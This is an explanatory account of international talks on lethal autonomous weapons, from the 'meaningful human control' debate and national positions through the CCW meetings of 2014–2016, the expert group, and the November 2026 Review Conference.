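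Countries did not agree on how to define lethal autonomous weapons systems until September 2026, when nearly 130 of them accepted a text as a first step toward talks on a possible treaty, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

### What did human control mean?

The British group Article 36 had suggested "meaningful human control" as a standard, and by May 2014 most of the states that spoke at the expert meeting supported some version of it. The phrase let governments express concern about autonomous weapons without first agreeing on a definition. It was also vague, and Germany and Switzerland asked what it meant. Ireland said control had to be effective and not just nominal.

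Richard Moyes of Article 36 gave a fuller account of human control in April 2016. He said people would need predictable and reliable technology, accurate information about the objective and the setting, the ability to judge and act in time, and a framework for accountability. His account did not settle how much control was enough. The ICRC had asked whether the required level would be the same in all circumstances.

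The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of its 2012 directive, to "meaningful human control", which it considered subjective. "Appropriate" is hardly more precise, but the more important difference was about when people have to exercise judgment. Meier said that the relationship between people and the machine extends through the whole development and use of a weapon, not just the decision to engage a target. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted people to control the selection of targets and every individual attack. A Harpy might meet the American standard if it was carefully tested and a commander made an informed decision to launch it, but the Campaign's standard would require a person to control the attack on each radar.

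France objected that meaningful human control over an autonomous weapon was a contradiction, because a weapon that people could meaningfully control was not autonomous. It also argued that the word "meaningful" gave no information about the weapons delegates were there to discuss. The contradiction follows from France's definition of an autonomous weapon as one with no link to any human. Under the broad definition there is no contradiction, because a weapon can select its own target within limits that a person has set on time, place and target type.

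Supporters of a ban could also accept France's logic and draw the opposite conclusion. Moyes proposed defining the weapons as systems with elements of autonomy that operate without meaningful human control. Under that definition, the contradiction would mark the boundary of what a treaty should prohibit. France argued that before using such a weapon, commanders would still judge the likely presence of civilians, the military advantage and the weapon's limitations. That is a form of human control, but it ends when the weapon is activated.

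The German chair of the 2016 meeting, Ambassador Michael Biontino, suggested "appropriate human involvement" as a compromise. The phrase was new, so no delegation had already opposed it. Biontino called it a "rapprochement" between the two standards, but the adopted text said only that views on the subject were critically important and called for further consideration. Both sides could accept the text because it did not require them to do anything.

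### Restrictions short of a ban

Several governments that did not call for a ban still wanted limits, and some of their positions were close to a ban in substance. Germany said in 2014 that it did not intend to have weapons that took life-and-death decisions away from human control, and that the international community should share this view. But instead of joining the call for a ban, it asked for more debate, work on definitions and greater openness about weapons reviews. Germany's stated intention did not bind other states, and a later German government could abandon it.

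Austria went further, arguing that weapons without meaningful human control violated humanitarian law and asking states to freeze their current programs and not start new ones. Its proposal resembled Heyns's moratorium but applied more clearly to development.

The Netherlands announced in April 2016 that it did not support deploying weapons that lacked meaningful human control. It also rejected a moratorium and promised to review its policy after five years. A government can consistently decide not to deploy a weapon and still want to study it. The Dutch policy left more room for development than Austria's proposal did.

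Switzerland proposed a "compliance-based" approach, in which states would start from the tasks that humanitarian law governs and ask what a weapon needed to perform them lawfully. Switzerland thought it was too early to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable systems. Canada and New Zealand liked the approach, and Russia called the Swiss working definition "interesting". The approach's breadth was probably part of its appeal, because a government could support it without committing to a ban or ruling one out.

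Japan said in 2014 that it had "no plans to develop" weapons that could commit murder with no human in the loop, and doubted that anyone needed them. Spain said in 2016 that it had no such weapons and did not intend to acquire any, though in 2014 it had called a moratorium premature because states had not yet defined its scope.

India was more concerned about inequality between states. In 2014 it asked for stronger controls that would not widen the technology gap between them or encourage governments to use force because their own side would suffer fewer casualties. India's rivals might have acquired the weapons first, or a treaty might have denied India technology that others already had. This may explain why it was suspicious of both the weapons and other countries' proposals to control them.

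### China's path to a partial ban

China was reserved at first. In May 2014 it said that the subject was more complicated than it had expected, and that it was difficult to review weapons without knowing what they were. It objected when campaigners called its attitude to the talks hesitant. In 2015 it proposed to "preemptively ban certain evil weapons", and repeated the proposal in April 2016, but the phrase did not specify which weapons. Wareham complained that China spent much of the 2016 meeting reacting to other states without explaining its own policy.

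At the CCW's Review Conference in December 2016, China was the only permanent member of the Security Council to say that a new international instrument was needed. This position fit China's earlier doubts about national reviews, but the Campaign did not add China to its list of states calling for a ban.

In April 2018 China called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing or producing them. Its position paper for that month's expert meeting defined the weapons very narrowly, as ones that would operate without human control for the whole of a task, could not be stopped once started, and would learn from their environment. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop, so the ban would have restricted China very little, and China could still have developed such weapons. The definition would again have excluded the Harpy.

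### Votes in the General Assembly

Votes in the UN General Assembly show what governments will support when none of them can block the result. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023. The United States and the United Kingdom voted for it, India and Russia voted against it, and China and Israel abstained. The resolution did not prohibit anything, so a vote in favor did not mean support for a ban.

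Later resolutions also passed by large majorities. The full Assembly adopted one in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (Klare, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). In November 2025 the committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a text asking the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025).

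These majorities did not bind the CCW. In November 2026, its members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that about 100 countries had backed talks aimed at regulation, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures.

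## How did informal meetings lead to a formal expert group?

Heyns presented his report to the Human Rights Council. In the debate of 30 May 2013, Brazil, France, Pakistan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States asked for the CCW to take up the subject, according to Wareham.

That October, in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, sixteen states supported the CCW as a forum. France's ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, proposed "an appropriate disarmament forum". He was about to chair the CCW's annual meeting, so he was well placed to put forward a mandate there. The parties adopted it by consensus on 15 November, less than six months after the Council's debate. Any one of them could have blocked it, but it committed them only to four days of informal discussion and a report by the chair.

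### What the change of forum meant

The CCW covers armed conflict but not policing, so the legal standard changed from human rights law to humanitarian law. Human rights law generally allows police to kill intentionally only when they have no other way to protect life, while humanitarian law lets soldiers attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat. Autonomous weapons are therefore easier to defend under humanitarian law.

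The move also gave every party a veto. Supporters of a ban had some reason to accept this, because the CCW's parties included all five permanent members of the Security Council, three of which (China, Russia and the United States) had stayed out of the landmine and cluster munition treaties. The countries most able to build autonomous weapons would at least have agreed to the text of a CCW protocol, although a protocol binds only the states that consent to it.

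### Three informal meetings

| Dates | Chair | States | Invited experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–16 May 2014 | Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel (France) | 87 | 18 | Chair's report |
| 13–17 April 2015 | Michael Biontino (Germany) | 90 | 30 | Chair's report |
| 11–15 April 2016 | Michael Biontino (Germany) | 94 | 34 | Chair's report and agreed recommendations |

The numbers of states come from Wareham, and the numbers of experts from Ethics & International Affairs, which gives 95 states for 2016. Wareham's report on the 2014 meeting also gives 86 states. By any of these counts, attendance was high for informal talks and rose each year.

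#### May 2014

Under the 2013 mandate, delegates were to discuss "questions related to emerging technologies" in the area of lethal autonomous weapons, within the CCW's objectives and purposes. Simon-Michel said he wanted them to learn more about the subject. After a general exchange of views, outside experts opened sessions on technical, ethical, legal and military questions.

The technical session included a debate between Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey, who had been arguing about such weapons for years. Arkin called humans "the weakest point in the kill chain" and said that well-designed robots could save civilian lives by behaving more ethically than soldiers can. Sharkey replied that proportionality requires the judgment of an experienced commander, because nobody can calculate how much military advantage is worth a civilian's life. Arkin had pictured a single country using the weapons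 in limited circumstances, but Sharkey expected them to spread widely. He said no one could know what would happen when different countries' machines met.

The two men were closer on policy than the debate format suggested. Arkin, who supported a moratorium, said nobody should deploy weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law. They disagreed about whether research might one day justify lifting the restriction, and a debate about existing technology could not settle that question.

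The legal session was less balanced. Its first three speakers, Nils Melzer, Marco Sassòli and Matthew Waxman of Columbia Law School, all thought autonomous weapons were not inherently illegal, and Waxman called a ban unnecessary and inappropriate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out that other legal experts disagreed with the panel. The choice of speakers mattered because few governments had their own policy yet, and many delegates were hearing the arguments for the first time.

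Simon-Michel had to report to the CCW's annual meeting "under his own responsibility". His report listed a preemptive ban among the possible ways forward and described the growing interest in meaningful human control. The delegates had not negotiated the report, so it did not commit them to anything. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had asked for a formal expert group to follow, but in November 2014 the parties agreed instead to hold a second informal meeting, one day longer than the first.

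#### April 2015

Biontino, who had led the technical session the year before, chaired the second meeting. Its mandate was again to discuss the subject. The sessions covered the technology, the characteristics of autonomous weapons, possible challenges to humanitarian law, and wider questions such as ethics and human rights.

Fifteen states gave their views in a multilateral forum for the first time in 2015, compared with seven in 2014. But the discussion had made little progress, and the second meeting ended like the first, with a report for which only the chair was responsible. Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, a French scholar who took part in the talks, wrote in Ethics & International Affairs that the main topics had stayed the same for three years: definition, human control, responsibility and legal review. He described campaigners and several states as increasingly impatient.

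The parties responded at their annual meeting on 13 November 2015, where the president, Ambassador Ravinatha Aryasinha of Sri Lanka, secured consensus for a third informal meeting with a broader mandate. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the experts "may agree by consensus on recommendations for further work" for the CCW's Review Conference in December 2016. Biontino would still submit a report in his personal capacity, but for the first time the delegates could also adopt their own text if none of them objected.

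#### April 2016

The third meeting had five themes: existing and expected autonomy, working definitions, humanitarian law, human rights and ethics, and security. The humanitarian law sessions dealt more than usual with how states review new weapons. Canada, France, the Holy See, Japan and Switzerland submitted papers in advance, as did the ICRC.

Wareham recorded that copies of Biontino's draft recommendations circulated in the room on Tuesday morning, while non-governmental organizations were addressing the meeting and asking for stronger action. Consultations followed on Wednesday, after the day's formal session, and the delegates adopted a final version on Friday.

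Most delegations agreed that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and the first draft called this a "common understanding". The wording was changed after objections from Pakistan and from Sharkey's International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which said that a number of states were developing such weapons. Opponents of a ban could have cited the original phrase as agreed proof that there was no urgency.

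### What the delegates recommended

The delegates recommended that the Review Conference "may decide to establish" a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts. Its members would study the subject and try to agree on "possible recommendations on options". This tentative wording did not require the conference to create the group or the group to recommend anything. Any recommendations would concern options, and the CCW's parties would still have to choose one by consensus.

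The list of topics was much broader. The group was to identify the characteristics of the weapons, work out a provisional definition, and consider how international law would apply to them. It was also to consider:

- compliance with humanitarian law
- ethical and moral questions
- effects on regional and global security
- whether the weapons would make armed conflict more likely
- the risk of an arms race
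- the spread of the weapons, including to armed groups
- risks from cyber operations

The list included nearly every concern that governments had raised since 2013, so no delegation had to give up its own. But it did not rank them, and a group could spend years on the list without reaching the question of a treaty.

Moving from informal to formal talks still had practical value. The CCW had used formal expert groups for two decades, on landmines, explosive remnants of war and cluster munitions. The new group was "open-ended", meaning that any state could attend, including those that had not joined the treaty. The UN would translate the key documents into its official languages, which would help smaller delegations follow the work. China and others had asked for arrangements that allowed broad participation. A formal group also creates an expectation of some result. Wareham welcomed the change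 for these reasons but called the recommendations unambitious, arguing that the group should have been aiming for more than "options".

### "The" or "an" appropriate forum?

In his first draft, Biontino called the CCW "the appropriate forum" for the subject. Algeria, Austria, Brazil, Cuba, Ecuador, Mexico and New Zealand wanted "an appropriate forum", which would allow for other forums. The seven states got the substance of what they wanted, since in the adopted text the delegates called the subject one of the CCW's "priorities" and added that they were "not prejudging discussions in other fora".

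Campaigners wanted this freedom because they feared delay. Wareham wrote that the Campaign supported an expert group "but not at any cost", and that governments had to avoid a long process with a weak result or none. If the Review Conference did not continue the work in a substantial way, states could start negotiating a ban elsewhere. States had done this twice before. In 1996 the CCW's parties adopted a landmine protocol that many considered weak, and Canada launched the talks that produced the 1997 ban. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after the CCW failed to deal with them effectively in 2006.

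Jeangène Vilmer thought supporters of a ban had a strategy to escape the consensus rule. In his view, they knew that they had little chance of winning a ban in the CCW and were determined to take the subject to places such as the Human Rights Council. He saw the same strategy when Egypt, Ireland and Switzerland argued that the talks should not be limited to *lethal* weapons. A wider scope would bring in policing, over which the CCW has no authority. France had brought the subject to the CCW, he wrote, and would have to watch for "leakage".

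These two readings are largely compatible. Wareham said openly that the Campaign might look elsewhere, and Jeangène Vilmer reported campaigners' complaints that certain states were using the consensus rule to stall. But his account fits some of the seven governments better than others. Algeria, Cuba, Ecuador and Mexico had called for a ban by the end of the meeting, but Austria, Brazil and New Zealand had not. Since 2013, Brazil had wanted the Human Rights Council to stay involved, and Switzerland, which wanted to discuss nonlethal weapons, considered a ban premature. A government could want a wider discussion because police might use the weapons, whether or not it supported a ban.

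China, which was not among the seven, also had doubts about the CCW. It argued that autonomous weapons were not purely conventional, since armed forces could also use them with nuclear weapons, and that an approach centered on humanitarian law was not enough. Jeangène Vilmer thought nuclear powers could use the link to nuclear weapons to silence the debate when it suited them.

### From six weeks to ten days

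The April meeting left open how long the group would meet. A proposal for about six weeks, spread over 2017 and 2018, had wide support, but the delegates instead added a footnote leaving the "appropriate period of time" to consultations before the Review Conference. Those consultations were to include the conference's Preparatory Committee, which met from 31 August to 2 September 2016 under Ambassador Tehmina Janjua of Pakistan, the first country to call for a ban. She then presided over the conference itself, which decided what to do next.

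The parties made that decision on 16 December 2016. Decision 1, in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), established the group, gave it ten days of meetings in 2017 and named Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India as chair. The group had to follow the April recommendations and report to the parties' next annual meeting.

Many delegations had wanted six weeks, or about thirty working days, but the group received ten. That was still twice as long as either of the last two informal meetings. The loss of the second year may have mattered more. Because the mandate covered only 2017, the group would need new consensus to continue, which gave every party another chance to stop or weaken it.

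The ten days of meetings depended on funding. The first session would run from 24 to 28 April 2017 if the parties met all the financial conditions by 1 March, and from 21 to 25 August if they did not. The second would run from 13 to 17 November. Some parties were behind on their contributions, and new UN accounting practices required the funds for a meeting 90 days in advance. Governments that paid late could therefore delay the talks without opposing them.

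#### Why nobody blocked it

Russia was the clearest skeptic and had called more formal talks premature. But most states explicitly supported the expert group in the opening exchange of the April 2016 meeting, none spoke against it there, and no party vetoed it in December.

Skeptical governments most likely did not block Decision 1 because it gave the group no mandate to negotiate a treaty and included no request for governments to suspend work on a weapon. They could attend, disagree and block an unwelcome recommendation later. A veto in December would have been riskier, because it would have given supporters of a ban a reason to start negotiations outside the CCW, where Russia could not have stopped them. A formal group also provided the broad participation China had requested.

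Supporters of a ban had their own reasons to accept an expert group, though it fell far short of what they wanted. It kept the subject on the agenda and the major military powers in the talks. If the group failed, supporters would have a stronger argument for pursuing a ban in another forum.

### The group after 2016

Gill's group could not hold its first session in April or August 2017 because the parties had not paid enough of their contributions. It first met from 13 to 17 November 2017, so it had only five of its ten planned days. It discussed the technology, its military effects, and legal and ethical questions. In its report, the group affirmed that humanitarian law applied fully to autonomous weapons and that the CCW offered "an appropriate framework" for the subject. It also recommended ten more days of meetings in 2018.

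The parties kept renewing the group's mandate. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, which are not legally binding. The 2023 mandate, quoted in a United Nations (2025) report, still relied on Decision 1 and the April 2016 recommendations. Under it, the group was to formulate, again by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument". This was more specific than "options", but the group still had no mandate to negotiate. The group adopted its final report under this mandate on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

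The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, then had to decide whether to start negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the conference in detail from the perspective of someone who wanted binding rules. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states were willing to try for a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

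The majority made further concessions during the last night. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, delegates were considering a proposal to negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By 3:30 a.m., the proposal used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

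The parties adopted this version, which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoni, was more hopeful than Løvold about its potential. He said the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Løvold concluded that states wanting binding rules would now have to pursue them outside the CCW, an alternative Wareham had raised in 2016.
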